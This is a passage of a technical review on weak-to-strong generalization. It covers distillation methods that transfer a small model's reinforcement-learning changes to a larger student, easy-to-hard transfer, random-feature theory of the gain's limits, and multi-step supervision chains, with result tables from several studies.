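Accuracy is a better guide to which supervisors help. For the 32B student on MATH-500, replacing the 1.5B reasoner with the 7B one as supervisor improved performance by 11.4%, while going from 7B to 32B added only 0.4%. Returns diminished as supervisors improved, though the student was also approaching its highest possible score on this test.

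### Transferring what training changed

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid the limits of imitation. They compare a small model before and after reinforcement learning and pass only the difference on to the student, similar to the contrastive method for chat answers.

They extend on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solution and learns to match the supervisor's next-token probabilities at each step. On-policy distillation is the "plain imitation" in the comparisons below.

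Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, replace the supervisor's probabilities with a combined target:

1. The student, Qwen3-8B, writes a solution.
2. At each token, three frozen models give probabilities for the next one: the original student, a small model before reinforcement learning and the same small model after it.
3. The method multiplies the original student's probability for each token by the factor by which reinforcement learning changed the small model's, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

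target ∝ p_student × (p_after / p_before)^α

4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards this target.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the better one a probability of 90%. Reinforcement learning has raised the small model's probability for that token from 30% to 50%. Plain imitation would pull the student down to 50%, but with α = 1 the combined target is about 95%.

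With Qwen3-4B as the small model, the average scores were:

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 8B student, untrained | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| 4B model after reinforcement learning | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| 8B student, plain imitation | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| 8B student, combined target | 51.8% | 60.9% |

The 4B model was weaker than the student only in size, since it started almost 32 points ahead on mathematics. A stricter test used the difference between the original Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 14.9% and 1.7% on mathematics, both below the student's 17.0%. This still raised the student to 23.0% on mathematics and from 57.6% to 58.8% on code.

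### On-policy reverse distillation

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, don't give the student a target from the small model at all. They use the small model to adjust the student's own reinforcement learning:

1. The student writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks them.
2. Reinforcement learning turns the results into an update g, a list of amounts by which to raise or lower the scores of the possible next tokens.
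3. The method calculates how reinforcement learning changed the small model's scores at the same point, and scales this change to length 1. This gives a direction, d.
4. It strengthens the part of g that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged:

new update = g + λ(d · g)d

With the usual λ = 0.5 and d = (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4). An update of (−3, 4) becomes (−4.5, 4), so the method also strengthens the student's moves away from the small model when the checker's results support them. Park and colleagues phase in this second effect because such moves are less reliable early in training.

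The student needs a checker with access to correct answers or tests, and the small model only speeds up learning from the checker's feedback, so this is not weak supervision in the usual sense.

| Task | Small model → student | Small model | Untrained student | Reinforcement learning alone | Plain imitation | Reverse distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4B → 8B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
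| Logic and puzzles | 4B → 8B | 44.7 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 55.2 |
| Code | 8B → 14B | 38.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use | 3B → 7B | 67.7 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

Each trained student's score is an average over five points during training, so both faster learning and a better final result raise it. On visual tool use, for example, the student finished at 70.0, above the small model.

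The mathematics gains may partly come from an ability the student already had. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode for long reasoning, which both research groups switched off. Park and colleagues suspect that training on longer answers can restore some of this behavior and cause sudden jumps in score. They repeated the mathematics experiment with base models, where this effect is weaker, and students trained with reverse distillation again learned much faster than those trained with the other methods.

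### Does the advantage over imitation grow with the gap?

In principle, plain imitation should do more harm the further ahead the student starts, because it pulls the student towards the supervisor. Neither study can confirm this, because Yu and colleagues used only one student size, and each student in the main experiments of Park and colleagues has about twice as many parameters as its small model. Reverse distillation beat imitation by about 12 points on mathematics and on logic and puzzles but by only about 2 on the other two tasks, so its advantage evidently depends a great deal on the task.

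The closest evidence comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Their method takes the change that reinforcement learning made to a small model's log-probabilities and uses it to reward the student for each token, with a penalty for moving too far from the original student. Reinforcement learning had raised their 1.5B model from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, which was still below the 7B student's starting score of 56.7%. Training the student to imitate the small model lowered its score to about 50%, while using the change as a reward raised it to 63.1%.

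Feng and colleagues also transferred the same change to two other students:

| Student | AIME 2024 | Errors removed | AIME 2025 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 19% | 36.8% → 43.2% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 15% | 40.5% → 48.8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 19% | 65.6% → 68.8% | 9% |

The share of errors removed shows no clear trend with the student's starting score. So a small model's training can still help a student that is well ahead of it, but three students from two families are too few to show how the benefit depends on the gap.

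Transferring the change isn't always better than imitation. When Park and colleagues tried Feng and colleagues' method on a student that initially performed worse than its small model, it averaged 37.8% over three tasks, compared with 45.7% for imitation. They used the original settings instead of tuning them for the new models, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. Reverse distillation also beat imitation when the small model was the student, by 3.8 points on one task and 29.2 on another, so its advantage isn't specific to weak supervisors and presumably comes partly from the checker.

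### When the supervisor is reliable only on easy problems

Filtering out a weak supervisor's mistakes leaves mostly easy problems, which may not teach the student to solve hard ones.

Early studies disagreed about how well training on easy problems prepares models for hard ones. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that it often worked on language tasks but not on the hardest chess puzzles. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes three studies from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues found that this didn't necessarily hold for models that write answers, but that reward models trained on easy problems could judge harder ones. Ding and colleagues got the best results when training and test problems were equally difficult.

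Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ratings of difficulty were part of the problem. They instead estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The difficulty estimates often correlated weakly with human measures. The correlation between estimated difficulty and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on grade-school mathematics problems but −0.08 on MATH. The problems a supervisor rates as easy may therefore differ from those people would consider easy.

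They then sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels and less on more distant ones, and it sometimes left a model worse than before. The pattern was broadly similar for models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, so larger students did not clearly avoid it. The training labels came from the benchmarks, so a supervisor's mistakes can't explain the result. But the training sets were small, with about 120 questions per level on ARC, and training on more data might have transferred better.

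The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small graph problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except ordinary fine-tuning improved performance on the larger problems, and reinforcement learning with GRPO did best. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

The theoretical paper *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes when easy supervision can be enough. In its model, a task needs an easy skill and a hard one. The student already has the hard skill from pretraining, and training on the supervisor's labels teaches the easy skill without erasing the hard one. The labels can't teach the hard skill, so a student that lacked it would gain little on hard problems.

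The scores from Yuan and colleagues allow a comparison with real weak supervisors. OlympiadBench is much harder than MATH-500: the 1.5B reasoner solved 59% of MATH-500 but only 21% of OlympiadBench. The table shows recovery over the untrained student, with reinforcement learning as the ceiling:

| Supervisor → student | MATH-500, all solutions | OlympiadBench, all solutions | MATH-500, correct only | OlympiadBench, correct only |
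|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B → 7B | −41% | −56% | 45% | 22% |
| 1.5B → 7B | 55% | 55% | 94% | 81% |
| 1.5B → 14B | 43% | 38% | 75% | 55% |
| 7B → 14B | 97% | 86% | 101% | 94% |

Students usually recovered less on the harder test, but the difference was much smaller than the drop in the supervisor's own score. When students trained only on correct solutions, recovery was lower on OlympiadBench for all four pairs. This would be expected if filtering out incorrect solutions removes hard problems, though filtering still helped on both tests. Any one of these figures could vary by about 10 percentage points by chance.

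*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used on-policy distillation to train students either on grade-school problems, which the supervisor could almost always solve, or on very hard ones, which it rarely could. Neither the supervisor's success rate nor the problems' difficulty alone determined whether the training was useful. Students trained on either extreme generally did worse than students trained on a more varied mixture, which suggests that a filter should keep a range of difficulty instead of only the answers most likely to be correct.

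Methods that rely on the student's own successes have a different weakness on hard problems. When all of the student's solutions fail, reverse distillation has no update to strengthen. Park and colleagues saw this with a 1.7B student on logic puzzles, where most of its answers were invalid. Reverse distillation stayed below 20% accuracy, while plain imitation of an 8B model reached 40.5%. They suggest briefly using imitation or fine-tuning first, until the student succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

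## What exactly solvable models say about the limits of the gain

A larger student model differs from a smaller one in what it knows, how much it can represent and how fast it learns, so experiments that compare language models of different sizes change all of these at once. Nobody can calculate in advance what such a student will learn from faulty labels. Theorists therefore also study much simpler models, whose errors they can work out mathematically. They can find the largest possible gain in these models and what produces it, but the results apply to language models only as far as the assumptions do.

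### Networks in which stronger means wider

The best-studied example is the random feature network, which has two layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by its own list of random numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of these units are the features. The random numbers never change, and training adjusts only the weights w in the second layer:

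prediction = w₁ · feature₁(x) + w₂ · feature₂(x) + … + w_m · feature_m(x)

Every unit gets its random numbers the same way, so the only difference between a weak model and a strong one is the number of units, m. Neither model is pretrained or has any prior knowledge.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) use random feature networks for both supervisor and student in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. The supervisor has a limited number of units but trains on unlimited correct labels, so all of its error comes from having too few units. The student has infinitely many units, starts with its weights at zero, and learns only from an unlimited supply of the supervisor's labels.

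Errors here are average squared errors, scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The student could reach zero error with correct labels, so PGR is 1 − (student's error / supervisor's error).

### Why the student has to stop early

The student learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. After training for a time t, it has picked up a share 1 − e^(−λt) of any pattern with learning speed λ. Suppose the correct answers consist of a pattern with speed 1, and the supervisor's labels also contain a mistaken pattern with speed 0.01:

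| Training time | Share of the correct pattern learned | Share of the mistaken pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 100% | 39% |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% |

A student that stops training at time 5 has learned nearly the whole task and very little of the supervisor's mistake. If it trains long enough, it becomes an exact copy of the supervisor and the gain disappears.

The supervisor's mistaken patterns arise because it is narrow and has only a limited set of random features. Each feature mixes many patterns, so when the supervisor combines features to fit the right patterns, it also picks up some wrong ones. A wide student could represent those wrong patterns too, and avoids learning them only because its training stops early.

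This resembles what happened on chat preferences in the GPT-4 family, where students at large gaps improved and then got worse. However, the argument assumes that the student quickly learns the patterns that make up correct answers and slowly learns most of those that make up mistakes. If the mistakes were quicker to learn, the student would learn them first, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's artificial errors on the longest questions.

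### At best, the square of the supervisor's error

For ReLU networks, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error becomes negligible relative to the supervisor's as the supervisor gets wider, so PGR approaches 1. They prove a more precise bound under Gaussian universality, the assumption that replacing the network's features with Gaussian random numbers would not change the errors. Under this assumption, the student's error is at most of the order of the supervisor's error to the power 1.49. For networks without the ReLU step and with a specially chosen input distribution, they prove a bound with exponent 2 without assuming universality. In their simulations, the best-fitting exponents were 1.85 with ReLU and 2.03 without.

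They also prove that no random feature student can do better than a power of 2, whatever its features and whenever it stops:

student's error ≥ ¾ · (supervisor's error)²

Ignoring the constant, the limits are:

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

(The paper's exact bound is slightly lower, at 0.009 for a supervisor at 0.1 and 0.19 for one at 0.5.) A student can be far better than a good supervisor, but not far better than one that is barely better than useless. Weakening the supervisor widens the gap and lowers the highest possible recovery, and the results for the GPT-4 family on language tasks and chess go in the same direction. The table can't show the effect of widening the gap by enlarging the student, because this student is already infinitely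 wide.

Geometry shows why the gain is limited. Treat each model's predictions as a point, with the useless model at the origin and the correct answers at distance 1 from it. A supervisor with a squared error of 0.5 sits at the closest point to the correct answers that it can reach, which by Pythagoras' theorem is √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.71 from the origin. The student starts at the origin and learns at most 100% of each pattern in the labels, so it never gets farther out than 0.71 either. That leaves it at least 0.29 short of the correct answers, a squared error of at least 0.086. A finer version of the argument raises this minimum to 0.19. The supervisor's predictions are too small overall, and its labels don't show how much to scale them up. In a chain, no later student gets farther from the origin, so the minimum of 0.086 applies however many students there are.

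The limit's reliance on scale is a reason to doubt that it carries over to yes-or-no tasks. Suppose the correct answers are +1 or −1, and a supervisor's labels are right 55% of the time, with random mistakes. A student that minimizes squared error will learn to predict +0.1 where the answer is +1, and −0.1 where it is −1. Its squared error is 0.9² = 0.81, not much better than the error of 1 it would get by always predicting 0, but every prediction has the right sign, so its accuracy is 100%. This is presumably part of why Wu and Sahai could prove that students sometimes learn to classify even when their labels approach random guesses.

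### Mistakes the student can remove and gaps it can't fill

Whether a student gets near the limit depends on what makes up the supervisor's error. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026), Oliveira and Paquette analyze the same kind of networks using formulas that approximate the errors when inputs have many dimensions. Their ReLU results depend on Gaussian universality and on the accuracy of these formulas, which closely match their simulations.

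They sort patterns by degree, a measure of how finely a pattern varies from one input to the next. Students learn high-degree patterns more slowly. If the inputs have d dimensions, a supervisor with d³ units can learn patterns of degree 2 but not degree 4, and one with d⁵ units can learn both. The table shows three of their cases, worked out for d = 100 with constants ignored:

| Correct answers | Supervisor's units | Supervisor's error | Best student's error | Power |
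|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 only | d³ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2 |
| Degree 2, plus a minute part of degree 4 | d⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5/3 |
| Degree 2, plus a small part of degree 4 | d³ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the first case, the student reaches the limit. In the second, it has to train longer to learn the degree-4 part, and by then it has also started to copy the supervisor's degree-4 mistakes, so no stopping time gives the full improvement.

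The first and third cases have the same number of supervisor units, the same supervisor error and the same ceiling, but opposite results. In the first, the supervisor's error is a by-product of its random features, and the student can leave it out. In the third, the supervisor lacks the degree-4 part of the answer altogether, so its labels don't contain that part and the student can improve by a constant factor at most. This is probably the paper's most useful result on how gains depend on the gap. Training can remove only the noise in a supervisor's error, and the error rate doesn't show how much is noise and how much is missing knowledge.

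When the supervisor can learn every part of the answer, the student's stopping point doesn't have to be very precise. The student improves a lot as long as it stops training after learning the highest degree in the correct answers and before reaching the degrees at the edge of the supervisor's ability, where most of the supervisor's mistakes are. A weaker supervisor's mistakes begin at a lower degree, so the range of good stopping points is narrower. This could be why overfitting was worse at large gaps in the GPT-4 family, though nobody has measured learning speeds in those models.

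### When the student improves faster with data

The supervisors so far had unlimited correct labels. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the supervisor n noisy labels and let both models use a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. They study how fast the errors fall as n grows. If the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ), γ is the scaling exponent. A hundred times as many labels cut the error tenfold when γ is 1/2, and about 22-fold when γ is 2/3.

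The answer depends on how well the supervisor's width and penalty suit its data:

| Supervisor | Can a student have a better exponent? |
|---|---|
| Optimally tuned | Never |
| Badly tuned, error mostly variance | Always, with the right settings |
| Badly tuned, error mostly bias | Sometimes |

Variance here means the error caused by noise in the correct labels. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits that noise, and in the worst case its error doesn't fall as it gets more data. A well-tuned student can filter out the noise and still improve at the best rate any method could achieve.

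Everything else counts as bias, including the chance effects of the supervisor's particular random features. A student can sometimes remove part of this bias too, even when the correct labels have no noise, but only if the student is wider than its supervisor and the correct answers are smooth enough.

The student of Medvedev and colleagues squares the error of a supervisor that is trained as well as possible. This is consistent with the result that an optimally tuned supervisor rules out a better exponent, because Medvedev and colleagues fix the supervisor's width however much data it has. By the standard of Wu and colleagues, a supervisor that is too narrow for its data is badly tuned.

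*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has a stricter result for ordinary ridge regression, about the error itself and not just the exponent. If the supervisor and student use the same inputs and the same kind of penalty, the student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was smaller than the optimum.

Gains of this kind come from the supervisor's poor training rather than the student's strength, and a developer could get the same exponent by tuning the supervisor properly. The student has to be effectively simpler than the supervisor, which is nearly the opposite of what "weak-to-strong" suggests. This simplicity can come from the student's penalty, its number of labels or its width. With unlimited weak labels, the penalty stops mattering, and the exponent improves only if the student is narrower than the supervisor.

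### How many weak labels are best

Training on a limited number of weak labels can have the same effect as a penalty or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi showed this in September 2026 with a supervisor and student that are the same linear model, both trained without a penalty or early stopping.

Suppose the model has 400 weights. With 400 or more weak labels, the student can solve for all of the supervisor's weights and becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, many sets of weights fit equally well. Training then picks the set whose weights are smallest overall, which keeps only part of what the supervisor learned. It keeps more in directions where the inputs vary a lot, which helps if the supervisor is more reliable in those directions. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, signal and error shrink together and there is no gain.

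In one of the paper's simulations, with a supervisor trained on 200 noisy labels, the student started to beat the supervisor at about 17 weak labels. In another, where the variation was concentrated in fewer directions, it took about 38. In both, the gain shrank towards zero as the number of weak labels approached 400. The student can also beat its supervisor over two separate ranges. When the correct labels were noisier, the student in the second simulation beat its supervisor with one or two weak labels, did worse with more, and beat it again from about 29.

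The picture changes when the student has more random features than its supervisor. In one of their examples, there are 400 input dimensions, of which 20 matter for the answer. The supervisor has 16 features and the student 320. Their formulas give the following:

| Weak labels | Student compared with supervisor |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 45 | Worse |
| About 45 to 143 | Better |
| About 143 to 650 | Worse |
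| More than about 650 | Better |

The student has 320 features. With fewer than 320 labels, the labels are the scarcer resource, which Zeinalpour and Najafi call the active bottleneck, and their number has to be neither too small nor too large. With more than 320 labels, the student's features are the bottleneck. They are too few to fully copy a rule over 400 dimensions, so more labels only make training less noisy. An intermediate number of labels is therefore best only if the student has enough features to copy its supervisor. If it had more than 400 features, more than 400 labels would again produce an exact copy.

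The closest evidence from language models comes from *Distillation Scaling Laws*, which finds that a larger student's advantage over its teacher disappears with enough pretraining data. In fine-tuning, a few thousand weak labels are far too few to determine all the weights of a model with billions of parameters, so having too many labels may rarely be a problem, though having too few might be.

### Averaging away variance

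Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, describe the gain in more general terms. Imagine training the same supervisor many times on different samples of data. Each copy makes somewhat different mistakes. For squared error,

average error of a supervisor = error of the average supervisor (bias) + spread around that average (variance)

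Suppose the bias is 0.15 and the variance 0.05. A single supervisor has an average error of 0.20. If a student trained on one supervisor's labels matched the average supervisor, its error would be 0.15, because training would have removed the variance and left the bias. The gain of 0.05 is also the student's average misfit to its supervisor, as in the earlier geometric identity, but here the student doesn't need to be able to represent the correct answers.

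In a ridge regression example with a random feature student, Xu and colleagues prove that the student approaches an average of supervisors, even though it never sees that average. The average covers only the supervisors that could have produced that same student, so the student still inherits some of the variance. If the supervisor's variance is B and there are half as many weak labels as input dimensions, a very wide student removes B/2. With a quarter as many labels as dimensions, it removes 3B/4. Having fewer labels than dimensions helps here for the same reason as in the active-bottleneck model. The example is favorable because, in the limit they study, the supervisor's predictions consist almost entirely of chance variation.

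In this example, a larger student comes closer to this average, but the gain levels off beyond a certain size. Xu and colleagues note that the largest student doesn't necessarily have the largest gain.

They tested the account on language models by fine-tuning several copies of a supervisor on separate parts of a dataset of product reviews. Students trained on the copies' combined predictions had a lower loss than students trained on one copy's labels, mainly because of lower variance, as the theory predicts. But in both the GPT-2 and Qwen families, bias was much larger than variance to begin with, and the main benefit of a larger student was lower bias, which averaging can't explain.

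Their results on preference data don't show a steady trend with size. On a helpfulness dataset, GPT2-Large scored 1.5 points higher than GPT2-Medium when both had a GPT-2 supervisor. Qwen-14B scored 2.4 points lower than Qwen-7B when both had a Qwen-1.8B supervisor. This could be the predicted levelling off, but two pairs of students are too few to distinguish that from noise.

For classification, the theory also implies that confident predictions by the student favor a gain, which would support using the confidence loss. In these experiments on preference data, the confidence loss beat ordinary training in all six comparisons on helpfulness but only one of six on harmlessness.

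### Pretrained students break the key assumptions

In most of these models, the students know nothing about the task before they see the weak labels, so they can't supply anything the supervisor lacks. Language models can, and Qwen3-14B presumably did when it came close to its ceiling on chess under a supervisor that solved few puzzles. Prior knowledge may well also explain the drop in bias that Xu and colleagues measured in larger students.

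Simple models can represent such an advantage. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student can beat even an optimally tuned supervisor if the student's penalty varies across directions in a way that suits the task. The paper suggests better pretraining as one source of such a penalty. In the theory of Yao and colleagues, pretraining instead places the student close to the right answer. The limits for random feature networks are therefore best read as limits on what a student can get from the labels alone.

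The assumption that features are fixed also fails, because fine-tuning usually changes a language model's internal features as well as its last layer. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that OpenAI got substantially larger gains in its experiments from fine-tuning the whole student than from training only a linear layer on top. A theory in which only the last layer learns could therefore underestimate the gain.

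None of these models reproduces the main trend in the GPT-4 family on language tasks, where recovery kept rising with student size. Some assume an infinitely wide student. Others require the student to be wider than the supervisor in one setting and narrower in another, or predict that the gain levels off. The larger GPT-4 students also had far more pretraining compute, which seems a likelier cause of the trend than width. The Pythia-6.9B checkpoints fit this explanation, since the student's accuracy after training on weak labels rose during early pretraining while its width stayed the same.

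## Crossing a large gap in several smaller steps

Among GPT-4-family models solving chess puzzles, recovery was highest when supervisor and student were close in size. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* also found that a student gained more from a supervisor nearer its own size. These results suggest crossing a wide gap through a chain of intermediate students, each only slightly more capable than its supervisor. This idea, called bootstrapping, is an old one in AI safety. People would supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model would supervise a more capable one, and so on.

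The procedure is simple:

1. Choose several pretrained models of increasing size, and train the smallest on correct labels.
2. Have the smallest model label a set of questions, and train the second on its labels.
3. Have the second model, which is now usually better than the first, label questions for the third.
4. Continue up to the largest model, and compare it with a copy trained directly on the smallest model's labels.

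### A chain helped on chess but hardly on other tasks

Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three rounds of training, using two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student. On chess, this chain of models raised PGR, especially for the largest students. With a single step, accuracy had leveled off as the gap widened, but with the chain it kept rising with student size. In preliminary experiments, the chain improved results only slightly on language tasks and not at all on chat preferences.

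Burns and colleagues find this intuitive given the single-step trends. PGR fell on chess as students grew larger, so several small steps should work better than one large step. PGR rose on language tasks and stayed roughly flat on preferences, so smaller steps offered no obvious advantage there.

That explanation is incomplete, because a chain can help even when PGR doesn't depend on the gap.

### How recovery compounds

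Take an invented example in which the first supervisor scores 30% and three students have ceilings of 40%, 50% and 60%. Each student recovers half of the gap between its own supervisor and its own ceiling:

| Step | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | Shortfall from ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| 2 | 35% | 50% | 42.5% | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 42.5% | 60% | 51.25% | 8.75 points |

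The whole chain recovers 21.25 of the 30 percentage points, a PGR of 0.71. A single step would reach only 45% with the same PGR of 0.5, and 36% with a PGR of 0.2.

The shortfall follows a simple rule:

new shortfall = (1 − PGR) × (old shortfall + rise in the ceiling)

Each step multiplies the shortfall it inherits by 1 − PGR. With a PGR of 0.5, the first student's 5-point shortfall shrinks to 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points after two more steps. Each step also adds some shortfall of its own, but if the ceiling keeps rising by 10 points per step, the total never exceeds 10 points, however long the chain. With a PGR of 0.1 at each step, the total would approach 90 points.

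The same calculation applies to something like the preference task, with a supervisor at 60%, ceilings of 65%, 70% and 75%, and a PGR of 0.1 at every step. One step gives 61.5% and the chain gives 62.8%, so the chain should nearly double PGR. Burns and colleagues saw no improvement. The 1.3-point difference may have been too small to notice in preliminary experiments, or the later steps may have recovered less than the first.

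There is a good reason why they might. The arithmetic assumes that a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes equally well at every step, but some mistakes may be easy for every student to copy. Suppose the first supervisor is wrong on 40% of questions. Every student copies its mistakes on a quarter of those (10 points) and corrects half of the rest:

| | Mistakes every student copies | Other mistakes | Total error |
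|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Student 1 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Student 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Student 3 | 10 | 3.75 | 13.75 |

If correct labels would bring each student to zero error, PGR falls from 0.38 in the first step to 0.30 and then 0.21. More steps bring the error closer to 10% but never below it. Students correct the easiest mistakes first, so later supervisors make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are hard to correct.

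Li and Cai's theory of linear students gives a starker result when applied twice. In this theory, a student inherits all of its supervisor's error that it can represent. If the second student can represent everything the first can, and has unlimited labels from it, the second becomes an exact copy of the first.

A chain can still beat a single step in this setting, because a small student filters out mistakes that a large one would have copied. But the small student also loses any part of the correct answers that it can't represent. If it removes 4 units of squared error, the chain ends up 2 units better than a single step when the student loses 2 units of the correct answers, and 1 unit worse when it loses 5. Unlike these students, language models have knowledge of their own, so a later student can correct mistakes instead of copying them.

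### From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B

In 2026, Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a longer chain on chess puzzles, starting with Qwen3-0.6B and ending with Qwen3-14B. They ran it once with naive labels and once with their trust filter, which keeps the labels most likely to be correct.

| Student | Naive, one step | Naive, chain | Filter, one step | Filter, chain | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
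| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 30.1% | 35.4% | 36.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 39.1% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 40.0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 36.3% and 39.9% for the 4B and 14B students with correct labels.)

With naive labels, the chain added only one point for the largest student, which had little room to improve in PGR because a single step already gave about 0.95. The 4B student had the lowest one-step PGR of the three, at 0.68, and gained the most from the chain, 3.1 points. This fits the GPT-4 result, where the chain most helped the large students that had recovered little in one step, but differences this small are only weak evidence.

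With the filter, the advantage of the chain grew from 1.5 to 2.1 to 4.1 points as the students got larger, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe as snowballing. They also trained the 14B student in one step on filtered labels from an 8B supervisor that hadn't come through the chain, and the student reached 46.1%. So about half of the chain's 4.1-point advantage could come from having a larger final supervisor. The remaining 2.1 points may come from the 8B model having become a better supervisor by learning from smaller models, but a difference that small could also be noise.

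The filter uses the supervisor's internal state, so each new supervisor needs its own filter, which must be trained on puzzles with known solutions. The filtered chain therefore uses correct labels to help remove mistakes at every step, whereas the naive chain uses them only at the start. This may be why the filtered chain's gains kept growing. Human supervisors could do the same only where they can still check some of the answers.

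### Why 48.2% doesn't beat perfect supervision

The final student scored 8 points higher than the same model trained on correct labels. This is possible because the correct labels were the listed solutions to a limited number of randomly chosen puzzles, equal to the number of weak labels.

In the one-step experiment, most of the 14B student's advantage over training on correct labels came from which puzzles the filter selected. A fair test of the chain would therefore compare it with training on correct labels for the puzzles selected in its last step, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

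The dataset's listed solutions are not always the only good moves. Judged against them, 4.7% of the filtered labels were wrong. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked such moves with Stockfish, a very strong chess program, many were as good as the listed solution or better, and about two thirds led to a forced checkmate. In the one-step experiment, replacing these moves with the listed solutions lowered the scores of all four students tested by 0.1 to 1.8 points. A student trained on the filtered labels can outperform one trained on the "correct" labels partly because some of the moves counted as wrong are good moves.

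### In mathematics, chains did slightly worse than one step

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested chains of Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and got the opposite result. They trained only the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with correct answers. The larger students learned by on-policy distillation, using solutions they generated. Some chains included every model size, while others skipped some sizes.

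Bao and colleagues also tried a version that passes on only the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model. The table shows each student's best score during training:

| Student | Ordinary, one step | Ordinary, chain | Change only, one step | Change only, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

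Every chain did worse than direct training from the 0.5B model, and longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. Most of the differences are about a point, and each comes from a single run, so the results are stronger evidence that chains don't help here than that they hurt performance.

The 3B student shows where the arithmetic breaks down. Its direct supervisor scored 39.8%, while its supervisor in the chain, a 1.5B model taught by the first, scored 53.0%. Taking the 73.6% that a 3B model reached through reinforcement learning as the ceiling, PGR was 0.64 in the direct step:

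(61.4 − 39.8) / (73.6 − 39.8) = 0.64

In the chain's last step, it was only 0.36:

(60.4 − 53.0) / (73.6 − 53.0) = 0.36

The second supervisor was much more accurate, but the student improved on it much less. Some of the 1.5B model's higher score presumably comes from knowledge it gained in pretraining, most of which a 3B model would already have. Bao and colleagues suggest that each step also loses part of what the first model learned from reinforcement learning.

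They fitted a formula to their results, with model sizes in billions of parameters and errors as fractions:

student's error ≈ 0.97 × (student's size)^−0.30 × (supervisor's size)^0.27 × (supervisor's error)^0.95

The formula applies to supervisors no larger than the student. Under it, the smaller of two supervisors with the same score is better, so replacing the 0.5B supervisor with a 1.5B one helps only if the new supervisor scores at least 56%. The 1.5B model in the chain scored 3 points below that. A 1.5B model trained by reinforcement learning scored 63.6%, but that training requires correct answers.

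The formula is based partly on the chains, so it isn't independent evidence about them. But Bao and colleagues also tested it on a new case. They stopped a 3B model's reinforcement learning early, when the model scored 66.0%, and used it to supervise a 7B student. The student scored 73.8%, close to the predicted 74.1% but below the 77.5% it reached under the lower-scoring 1.5B model. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs in a chain.

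A chain of smaller steps may not help when students copy the supervisor's written solutions. One pass over the 0.5B model's solutions pulled every student down to about that model's score. Further on-policy training didn't repair the damage, and the final deficit grew from 6.6 points for the 3B student to 19.4 for the 14B student. If each student in a chain also ended up near its supervisor's score, the last student would score about as low as the first supervisor.

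### How many steps?

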